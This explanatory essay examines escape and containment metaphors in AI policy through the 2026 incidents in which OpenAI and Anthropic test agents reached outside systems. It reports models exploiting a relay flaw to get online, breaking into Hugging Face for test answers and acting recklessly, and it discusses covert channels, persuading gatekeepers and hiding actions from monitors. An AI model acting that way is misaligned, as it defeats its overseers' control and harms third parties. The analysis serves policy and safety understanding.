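# Containment and Escape Metaphors in AI Policy, Compared with How AI Agents Fail

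## What does it mean to say that an AI system "escaped"?

In discussions of AI risk, containment means keeping a system's effects inside a set boundary, and an escape happens when that boundary fails. Both words are older than AI. Laboratories contain viruses, reactor buildings contain radioactive material, American diplomats spent decades containing the Soviet Union, and programmers contain code they do not trust. Much of this vocabulary now appears in AI laws, company safety policies and legislative hearings. In the summer of 2026, reporters applied it to real events after the developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had broken into other organisations' computers.

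The AI systems in question are agents, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines as "AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world". A chatbot can suggest a restaurant, while an agent built on the same model can use software tools over many steps to check your calendar, open the restaurant's website and book the table. An agent can therefore act somewhere it shouldn't, and when it does, people most often say it "escaped".

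### Two descriptions of the same events

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry of 10 August 2026, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that "escaped controlled environments during security tests" and evaded "containment protocols". The entry of 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, covers the Anthropic cases again but does not describe them as escapes. It attributes the models' access to the systems of three organisations to "misconfigured test environments".

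The site marks both summaries as AI-generated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort clusters of news articles into "incidents", where harm occurred, and "hazards", where it plausibly could. A language model then writes the title and summary from three articles in highly ranked outlets. The OECD does not verify the articles and disclaims the views in them. The summaries are therefore decent evidence of how newspapers told the story, but not of any OECD finding about what the agents did. The procedure can also produce inconsistent results. The August summary describes agents causing "cybersecurity breaches", yet the label beneath it is "hazard", with the explanation that the coverage described no actual harm.

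Still, each summary is a small threat model, which is a statement of what could go wrong, who would cause it, how, and what harm would result. People use threat models to choose defences. For example, a cyclist who worries about thieves buys a heavier lock, but this wastes money if the real danger is that the cyclist forgets to close the lock.

| | Entry of 10 August | Entry of 1 September |
|---|---|---|
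| What acts | Agents, "autonomously" | Models, in test environments that people had set up wrongly |
| Route | Past the containment | Through the faulty set-up |
| Response reported | Demands in Congress for testimony and stricter oversight | A temporary halt in training, tighter security, organisational changes |
| Label | Hazard | Incident |
| Repair that suggests itself | Stronger isolation, closer guarding, perhaps a ban on such agents | Checking the network settings before each test, and settling whose job that is |

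The last row is an inference from the wording, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) supports the right-hand column. The company attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests. It listed measures that could have helped, including validating every internet path beforehand, watching the logs in real time, and telling the model which systems were in scope.

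The September wording was not neutral, however. "Misconfiguration" was Anthropic's own term, and a company has reasons to blame settings rather than its product. The term also left out the models' conduct. In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that its models had shown "biased reasoning", explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Someone who had read only about misconfigured environments would have fixed the network and left the model unchanged. Anthropic still held that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so the September summary was accurate but incomplete.

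### The five parts of the escape picture

"Escape" is a metaphor in most of these uses. *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, gives the standard account of how metaphors work. It describes metaphor as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". In its best-known example, ARGUMENT IS WAR, English speakers attack positions, defend claims, and win or lose arguments. Lakoff and Johnson asked readers to imagine a culture that treated argument as a dance instead. Its members would argue so differently that outsiders might not recognise what they were doing as arguing.

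On this view, a metaphor carries over structure as well as vocabulary. Lakoff (1993) described metaphor as a mapping across conceptual domains that happens in thought, with the words following from it. When people understand argument as war, the other person becomes an opponent and conceding a point becomes a loss, though no one has argued for either idea. Some researchers doubt that the theory describes what goes on in people's heads. The AI case requires only the weaker claim that a familiar scene supplies roles and expectations for an unfamiliar one. The familiar scene here is a prison, a zoo or a high-security laboratory, and it has five parts.

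1. A captive with a will of its own. The captive wants to be out, whatever else it is doing. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's models "managed to slip out of their shackles".

2. A wall. It separates inside from outside, and it either holds or fails. One headline in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has AI models "breaking out of their cages".

3. A keeper, whose job is to hold the captive in. The same headline goes on: "Their creators are scrambling."

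4. An outside world that was safe before. The danger arrives with the captive.

5. Recapture or destruction. The story ends when the captive is back behind the wall or dead.

Each part of the escape metaphor carries an assumption that may not fit, including the assumption that the system has a will. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, suggests replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". Similarly, "the agent escaped" would become "the agent's requests reached machines outside the test network". This wording doesn't specify the cause, which could be a drive to get out, an instruction, or a wrong setting. But it may leave out too much. OpenAI reported that its models spent a substantial amount of computing effort looking for a way onto the internet, and a description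 that excludes purposeful search would omit this.

The developers in the 2026 cases are also an awkward match for the zookeeper, because they had told their models to break into computers as a test of skill, and a keeper does not tell a tiger to hunt. Weak security outside the tests also played a part. Anthropic's models got into real companies with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, that any human intruder could have used. Recapture is the part of the metaphor that best matches what happened, since OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an unreleased model that had taken part in its incident. But switching off one model does not fix a bad setting, which will still be there for the next model.

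An account can also keep only some parts of the escape metaphor. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed the testers and quoted a security executive who saw "preventable security mistakes" and no "autonomous rebellion". This version drops the AI's will to escape but keeps the wall and someone who should have shut the door. Anthropic illustrated its later assessment with a small robot that stays under a glass dome while a red line runs out through the glass to the internet.

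*AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of metaphors for AI, identifies five stages at which such metaphors help to shape a technology and the response to it, beginning with innovation itself. The choice of metaphor matters because one adopted at an early stage can determine which questions people ask at later stages.

### The engineers' vocabulary

Computer security has its own terms for containment and escape, and most of them concern access. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to limit what the code inside it can reach. For example, a web browser lets a page run a game on your screen without letting it read the files on your disk. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term by permissions, although the word suggests a box with sides. Under that definition, the application runs with its permissions "restricted to an essential set", usually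 without access to the file system or the network.

A system's permissions are what it is technically able and allowed to do, which may be far more than its task needs. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, includes the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In another example, an organisation gives an agent that installs security updates broad power to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of who has been probing the network. The escape metaphor doesn't fit this case, because the agent stayed within its permissions throughout and had no barrier to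 cross.

The five countries' agencies put least privilege first among their remedies. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines the rule as restricting access to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". Under this rule, even a trustworthy cleaner gets the key to the front door but not the combination of the safe, because the rule limits the damage from honest mistakes and stolen keys as well as from dishonesty.

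A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system open or connected in a way the people who chose it did not intend. For example, someone might mean to share a document with three people but set it to "anyone with the link". A sandbox depends largely on permissions, which are also settings, so a misconfigured sandbox may provide no barrier where the mistake lies. The people in charge can believe for months that the sandbox is working, as Anthropic and its contractor did.

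Reward hacking is a different kind of failure because it concerns what the agent is aiming at. It means scoring well on a task in a way the designers did not intend. The joint guidance, which uses the related term "specification gaming", gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a server's uptime and switches off security updates because they require restarts. OpenAI's incident was similar. By the company's account, the models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test they were taking. Getting out was therefore a step towards a higher score, whereas the image of an escaping captive suggests it was the aim.

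This vocabulary does not rule out worse behaviour. The same guidance warns that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, which is close to what the escape metaphor describes. It classes that danger as behavioural, along with ambiguous instructions and manipulation by outsiders, and treats privileges and configuration separately. An organisation can then ask which of these risks it is exposed to, without assuming it is the most dramatic one.

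### Strict and loose senses of "escape"

Security engineers use the word "escape" in a precise sense. *Escape to Host*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques from the American non-profit MITRE, describes adversaries who "break out of a container to gain access to the underlying host". A container is a sealed-off compartment for running software, and the host is the computer it runs on. More generally, a sandbox escape in the strict sense means getting past an enforced boundary that was working at the time. The definition does not depend on motive. In MITRE's description, the adversary who escapes is a human attacker working through code, and the code is not assumed to want anything.

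In this sense, the claim that an AI system escaped can be literally true. OpenAI (2026) reported that its test environment had no direct internet access and could only fetch software packages through an internal relay. The models found and exploited a flaw that the relay's maker did not know about, then worked their way to a machine with internet access.

In the loose sense, an AI system escapes whenever it acts outside its intended area, whether or not a barrier stood in the way. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), a second entry dated 10 August, lists Anthropic's models among those that "autonomously escaped", although Anthropic says they left by "an open path". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* also says Anthropic's models escaped a sandbox, but largely blames minor operational mistakes that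 gave the agents online access. Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree* applies the idea most broadly, covering both Anthropic's agents, which had internet access by accident, and agents in a British government test, which were given access deliberately and misused it.

The senses of "escape" are not perfectly distinct. MITRE's *TID-207*, an entry on container escapes, counts excessive permissions and other misconfigurations among the weaknesses that let an attacker out. A strict escape therefore does not require a sophisticated exploit, and defeating a poorly configured barrier still counts. In the case Anthropic described, the route to the internet was open, so the models had no barrier there to defeat.

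An AI system can escape, even in the strict sense, without going anywhere. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry dated 31 July, reports that agents "escaped containment environments" and caused breaches at other companies, "though no agents left OpenAI's network". Both statements can be true because a model is a very large file of numbers, its weights, running on somebody's computers, and it can send commands to a machine on another continent while the file stays where it is. Moving the weights out without authorisation would be exfiltration, which needs a different remedy. Shutting down the developer's servers stops a model that is sending commands from them, but not a copy running elsewhere. Anthropic reported that none of its models had exfiltrated itself.

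## Where did the picture come from, and how much of it is fiction?

The escape picture comes partly from science fiction. Some of the first people to write about dangerous machines openly mentioned novels, and one film prompted a question from an American president. But most of the famous stories about artificial beings have no captive, and computer scientists, biologists, nuclear engineers and diplomats had their own reasons to talk about containment.

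### What happens in the stories

The table compares six well-known stories with the five parts of the picture: a captive with a will, a wall, a keeper, a safe outside world, and recapture or destruction.

| Story | What happens | Parts it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The genie in the bottle (*The Thousand and One Nights*) | A fisherman opens a sealed jar. The jinni inside, King Solomon's prisoner for centuries, has sworn to kill whoever frees it. | All five |
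| The golem of Prague (Jewish legend) | A rabbi makes a clay servant to protect his community. In some versions it turns violent and he removes the holy name that gives it life. | A keeper and a destruction, but no wall |
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | A student brings a creature to life, runs away in disgust and leaves it to wander off. After people reject it, it kills those he loves. | A will and a safe outside world; the keeper deserts his post |
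| *R.U.R.* (1920) | A factory sells artificial workers, the first "robots", all over the world. They rebel and kill almost everyone. | A will; the only wall shelters the last humans |
| *Colossus* (1966) | The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons and seals it in a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. It starts giving orders. | A will, and a wall that shuts the keepers out |
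| *WarGames* (1983) | A teenager looking for games dials into a military computer and starts a simulation, which the machine carries towards a real missile launch. | A wall with a gap in it, but a human gets in through it |

Only the genie story has every element of the picture, including the recapture. The fisherman says he can't believe such a huge creature ever fitted into the jar, and the genie climbs back in to prove that he did. Even in this story, the genie gets out because the fisherman opens the jar, not by breaking out.

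The other plots are closer to the engineers' categories than to a jailbreak. *Colossus* is about permissions, since the builders gave the machine the missiles and made sure they could not take them back. In one popular golem tale, the golem is sent to fetch water and keeps fetching it until the house floods, a side effect of following an order too literally. The stories most often supply the idea that the machine has a will of its own. The idea of a wall that contains it comes partly from other sources.

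### How the idea entered technical writing

Worries about controlling intelligent machines are about as old as the field. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning by the British mathematician Alan Turing that people would feel humbled by thinking machines even if they could keep them "in a subservient position", perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments. In another talk that year, included in Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of such ideas, Turing said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In the same sentence he mentioned *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a people who have destroyed their machines for fear of being overtaken. Fiction was therefore present from the start, but Butler's story was about machines that evolve, and the only safeguard Turing mentioned was switching off the power.

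The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

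Good then remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. The next sentence, in the passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints, is "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good openly acknowledged the influence of science fiction, but did not take the idea of an imprisoned machine from it. The machine was to be docile and to help with its own control, and the paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building one soon. Good also influenced science fiction, later advising Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship rather than being imprisoned in it, and kills most of the crew.

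Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made confinement a central topic of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The essay responds to Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist who had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by binding them with rules or confining them physically and then examining their results.

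Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared a confined machine to a person shut in a house who can exchange only limited messages with masters outside. The prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, so a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. The prisoner would have years to come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set the prisoner free. Vinge also rejected built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

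Vinge's house analogy is a good argument that a limited channel may not stay limited when the captive thinks much faster than its keepers. It isn't evidence that a machine would want to leave, because the captive in the analogy is a human, who would already want to escape. Vinge also quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, replacing its remark about science fiction with an ellipsis.

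In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested a similar argument on people. One player acted as an AI in sealed hardware, and the other as a gatekeeper with the power to release it. They typed to each other for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win by refusing to release the AI. Yudkowsky played the AI, offered no real-world bribes, and owed the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he failed. Under the rules he wrote afterwards, tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words did not count, and neither player could reveal what they had said.

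In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky recounted winning both games. After people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars, he played three more, won the first, lost the next two and stopped. He described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the secrecy rule means nobody else can examine how he won. The games also changed the barrier to escape, which was now only one person's resolve rather than any software.

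The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject a fuller academic treatment, calling it "boxing". Bostrom distinguished physical containment, such as keeping a machine off the internet and behind a metal mesh that blocks radio signals, from informational containment, which restricts what it can tell people. He listed boxing as one of several ways to control a system, along with giving it incentives to behave, limiting its abilities, and setting tripwires that shut it down at signs of trouble. He considered boxing a worthwhile extra precaution but did not think people should rely on it, because a tighter box makes the machine less useful and a sufficiently clever machine might persuade its gatekeepers to let it out.

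### Containment without fiction

In 1973, twenty years before Vinge's essay, the American computer scientist Butler Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. Suppose you give your accounts to someone else's tax program. The program needs the figures, but its owner should not see them. Lampson listed ways they could leak anyway. The program could save them in a file for its owner, or it could encode them in the bill. A bill that can come to any of 1,024 amounts can carry ten bits of your data. The program could also vary how heavily it used the computer, in a pattern that another program could observe. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, because nobody had intended it for communication at all.

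A program that could not call on anything outside itself would be safe, but Lampson considered that rule too restrictive for practical use. To "contain" a program here means to control where information goes. The program stays where it is, and any bad intentions are those of the person who wrote it. Still, Vinge's prisoner and Lampson's tax program both send out something extra through a channel that has to stay open. Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) later made the connection explicit, adapting Lampson's problem to superintelligent AI and calling the result the AI confinement problem.

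Biologists use "containment" in a more physical sense, for the working practices, equipment and building design that keep infectious material away from staff and the public. American health agencies sort laboratories into four biosafety levels, which several AI developers later took as a model for their own safety levels. At level 1, for microbes not known to cause disease in healthy adults, an ordinary bench and a sink are enough. At level 4, for agents such as the Ebola virus, staff work in air-supplied suits or through sealed cabinets. A virus gets out without planning to, on a glove, through a needle-stick or in the lungs of someone who goes home, so a large part of biosafety is about people's habits. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, molecular biologists also adopted biological containment, which depends less on physical barriers because it uses strains too weak to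 survive outside the laboratory.

Most power reactors sit inside a containment building, usually a shell of reinforced concrete with a steel lining. It is the last of several barriers, after the metal cladding of the fuel and the sealed cooling system. Engineers design it to withstand the pressure of a specified accident. They allow it to leak a little, typically a fraction of one per cent of the building's air per day, and test it against that limit. The escape picture has no such tolerance, since its wall either holds or fails.

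The diplomat George Kennan gave "containment" its political meaning in 1947, when he called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies" in a *Foreign Affairs* article signed "X". This is the only non-fictional meaning in which the contained party has a will of its own. But Kennan proposed resisting Soviet pressure wherever it appeared, not locking the Soviet Union up. The United States would wait, possibly for decades, for the Soviet system to mellow or break up.

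### *WarGames* goes to Washington

*WarGames* is the best-documented case of a film influencing computer policy. The story begins in 1967, when Willis Ware, an engineer who headed computer science at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, wrote a paper about the risks of connecting computers to networks. He warned that once people could reach a machine from unprotected places, anyone with the right skills could break in. According to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), the warnings "went unheeded for decades".

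In 1980 the screenwriters Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes were writing a film in which a teenager dials into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. They asked Ware, who had helped design software for the real machine, whether this was plausible. Ware told them that the computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. The film's famous break-in therefore uses a path that people had opened for their own convenience.

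The film reached the president through a family friendship. Ronald and Nancy Reagan had been regular dinner guests of Lasker's parents, and Lasker recalls arranging the screening with the First Lady's office in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*. The Reagans watched *WarGames* with their staff at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, remembers that Mrs Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said yes, but he was referring to the scene in which the hero uses the ring-pull of a drinks can to get a free call from a payphone, which he had done himself.

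Four days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms talks, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and sixteen members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Vessey's answer came from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic eavesdropping agency. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that others could one day do the same to the United States.

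According to Kaplan, this exchange led through a series of memos and studies to NSDD-145, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, which Reagan signed fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984. The directive is about "interception, unauthorized electronic access" and similar intrusions by foreign nations, terrorists and criminals. The published text does not mention a computer acting on its own initiative, which is what nearly starts the war in the film.

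It is unclear how much of this the film caused, since the government already had a policy to build on. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) shows that the Ford administration had directed the NSA to help protect private networks from Soviet interception, and that a directive on protecting telecommunications followed in 1977. The CIA's files contain an early draft of NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with an official's covering note dated 7 September 1983. The official wrote that a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite the 1977 directive, and that the group first met on 29 August to look at a draft by the NSA. The official thought one addition "significantly changes the scope" of the policy, because it now covered computers as well as communications.

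Neither the draft nor the final directive mentions *WarGames*, but that is weak evidence against its influence, since presidents rarely cite films in national security directives. The timing fits Kaplan's account, and Reagan had asked about computers. But the officials who drafted the policy had worried about interception for years, and they may well have extended the policy to computers without him. The most defensible reading is that the film brought an old concern to the president's attention.

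The debates in Congress have a similar history. More than eight months before *WarGames* opened, a House subcommittee held a hearing on a computer-crime bill, the *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act*, in September 1982. In the summer of 1983, newspapers reported that a group of young hackers called the "414s" had broken into government and company computers. One of them, seventeen-year-old Neal Patrick, testified to another House subcommittee that September. BRG's *Nervous System* describes him as a fan of *WarGames*. Members of Congress also watched clips of the film at hearings on hacking legislation, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), by the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston. In 1984 Congress passed the first federal law against hacking, the forerunner of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

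The subcommittee that heard Patrick also heard from Ware. Its report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), acknowledged that the media kept concentrating on hackers and other outsiders, but found that the greatest threat was still "personnel who are authorized to access" the computers. The subcommittee recommended stricter clearance and training for federal workers who handled sensitive data.

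Kaplan describes NSDD-145 as putting the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including private ones. The published text only directs the government to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" the private sector. Even so, Representative Jack Brooks of Texas objected to giving an agency for foreign eavesdropping a domestic role and got a law passed to override the directive. The dispute was mostly about who should be in charge. The GAO had told Congress in June 1985, in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, that the directive was consistent with the main thrust of the subcommittee's own recommendations.

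People saw different dangers in *WarGames*. In a review quoted in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, the critic Roger Ebert thought its message was that one of these "sublimely confident thinking machines" would eventually blow everyone up. Weinberg saw another reason to get rid of nuclear weapons, though he denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on them. The directive and the hacking law dealt with the human intruder, not the AI. The film is therefore good evidence that fiction can influence policy, but not that policymakers got the idea of an escaping AI from it.

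### How strong are the links?

A link counts as documented here if someone involved acknowledged it or a witness recorded it. It counts as plausible if the timing and subject fit but other causes could explain the result. It counts as a resemblance if only the plots or the words are alike.

| Link | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction to Turing's and Good's warnings about control | Documented | Both mentioned fiction in the passages concerned |
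| Lampson's confinement problem to AI confinement | Documented | Yampolskiy adapted it by name |
| Biosafety levels to AI developers' safety levels | Documented | Developers acknowledged the model |
| *WarGames* to Reagan's question | Documented | Reagan described the plot when he asked it |
| *WarGames* to NSDD-145 and the 1984 hacking law | Plausible | The film drew attention to both subjects, but officials and legislators were already working on them |
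| Science fiction to Vinge's captive that gets free | Plausible | Vinge wrote fiction and discussed Asimov, but argued from an analogy of his own |
| The golem, *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.* and *Colossus* to the escape picture | Mere resemblance | They share a dangerous creation, but nobody in them breaks out of confinement |
| Reactor buildings and Kennan's doctrine to AI containment | Mere resemblance | They share a word, but one allows for leaks and the other has no enclosure |

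## How do laws and bills describe a system getting out of control?

Few of the laws and bills on powerful AI use the word "escape". They usually refer to "loss of control" or "evading the control of" a developer, and legislators attach very different conditions to these phrases. California requires a loss of control to be reported only if it has killed or injured someone. One bill in Congress would require a report within three days whether or not anyone was hurt. Under another, the main test is what goal the AI system was pursuing.

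The American texts mostly cover "frontier models", the largest general-purpose models. Several draw the line at 10^26 computing operations in training. Most also require developers to report a category of events, usually called critical safety incidents, to the government, so a text's definition of that category determines what developers must report.

### Which texts are in force

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 came first, in California in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to report safety incidents, including "escape of the model weights", within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, found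 the same pattern across the states, with the most demanding proposals failing and more modest ones that resembled what companies already did becoming law.

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The text, reprinted in the AGORA policy database as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), took the phrase "escape of the model weights" from SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The rewrite follows SB 53 closely and no longer mentions escape. It cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations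 from $30 million to $3 million.

Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), a legal database entry, lists 19 March as the old version's effective date, so that version may have been law for about a week before the signing.

In 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions almost word for word. Large developers must register with the state from January 2027. They must publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors from January 2028.

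The federal texts are all bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

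A broader federal definition could in practice replace the narrower state definitions. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, and the New York State Senate's published text has a similar provision for incident reports.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation group METR for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the Code's safety chapter. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show in other ways that they comply. The European Commission expected signatories to follow the Code from August 2025 and set August 2026 for the start of enforcement.

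### The operative words

| Text and status in late 2026 | Words used | Subject of the verb | Must harm occur? | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | "escape of the model weights" | The weights | No, but the event must demonstrably raise the risk of mass harm | Report within 72 hours |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York, since replaced) | The same phrase; also a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" | The weights; the model | No, with a similar condition about risk | Report within 72 hours |
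| SB 53 (California, in force) | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | The model | Not for the duty to assess the risk; yes for the duty to report | Large developers assess and manage the risk |
| SB 53 again | "Loss of control of a frontier model" | None; the developer or user is presumably the one who loses control | Yes, death or bodily injury | Report within 15 days |
| RAISE Act as rewritten (from January 2027) and Illinois act (in stages from January 2027) | Both SB 53 phrases | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but report within 72 hours |
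| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | "Loss of control of such model" | None, as in SB 53 | No | Report within 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | "loss-of-control scenario", meaning pursuit of an unintended goal | The AI system | No | Report within 15 days; the government may order a shutdown |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | "loss-of-control scenario", with a longer list of meanings | The AI system | No | Submit to federal testing before release |
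| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | "Loss of control" | People, who can no longer direct or stop the model | Not for the duty to assess the risk | Assess and manage the risk |

### Models that evade and people who lose control

"Evading" normally describes someone who is trying to get away, such as a tax evader. "Loss of control" describes something that happens to the people in charge, and it doesn't imply that the thing they were controlling intended anything. A driver who hits a patch of ice, for example, loses control of the car. The phrase can therefore cover a bug or a wrong setting as well as a model that resists its developer.

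SB 53 uses both phrases. "Evading the control" appears in its definition of a catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reprints. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Although the model does the evading, the definition covers the company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of it. The statute puts the duties on the developer, even though the escape metaphor focuses attention on the model.

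In the original RAISE Act, "escape" is the last item in a list that also includes theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release and unauthorised access. Outsiders or dishonest employees commit most of these, and inadvertent release is a mistake by the developer. "Escape" is the only item with no human actor. It presumably covers a model that copies its own weights elsewhere, but the act does not define the word, which could also mean a passive leak, as when gas escapes from a pipe.

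The same definition also included a category that doesn't describe an escape, "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". A badly configured test network could have qualified, provided the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York's rewrite removed both the metaphor and this category, which left less room for ordinary failures.

Later texts still describe models as agents with purposes. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer. The Kill Switch Act goes further and lists an AI system's concealment of a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. This wording is useful because a developer that looks only for broken barriers may miss a model that hides what it is doing. But an investigator would have to infer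 an intention from logs and behaviour, and the Kill Switch Act gives no test for doing so.

### What counts as a loss of control?

SB 53, the laws modelled on it and the FRONTIER Act do not define "loss of control", although the FRONTIER Act defines 22 other terms. A company's lawyers could reasonably read the phrase as a lasting inability to stop a model, as any serious departure from instructions, or as something in between. The ambiguity matters most in the FRONTIER Act, because the phrase there is not limited to cases that cause injury.

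The EU Code defines loss of control as the risk that humans will no longer be able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources of that risk, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. These sources are close to the escape metaphor, but the definition depends on whether people can still intervene.

The Kill Switch Act bases its definition on goals. A loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples:

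- behaving contrary to instructions in a high-stakes setting, such as critical infrastructure
- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

These tests can give opposite answers. A model that pursues the wrong goal but stops as soon as someone presses a button meets the Kill Switch Act's definition, although its operator could always stop it. An agent might also keep doing a legitimate task after its operator gets locked out of the account that runs it. In that case, people can no longer direct the agent, but its goal is still the intended one.

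Reward hacking is harder to classify because the bill does not settle whether an intermediate step counts as a goal. When an agent breaks a rule to get a higher score, its goal could be the score, which its developers wanted, or the rule-breaking, which they did not. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) blurred the point by describing a loss-of-control scenario as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. That description would cover an accident by an agent pursuing the goal its developers intended, but the bill's wording may not.

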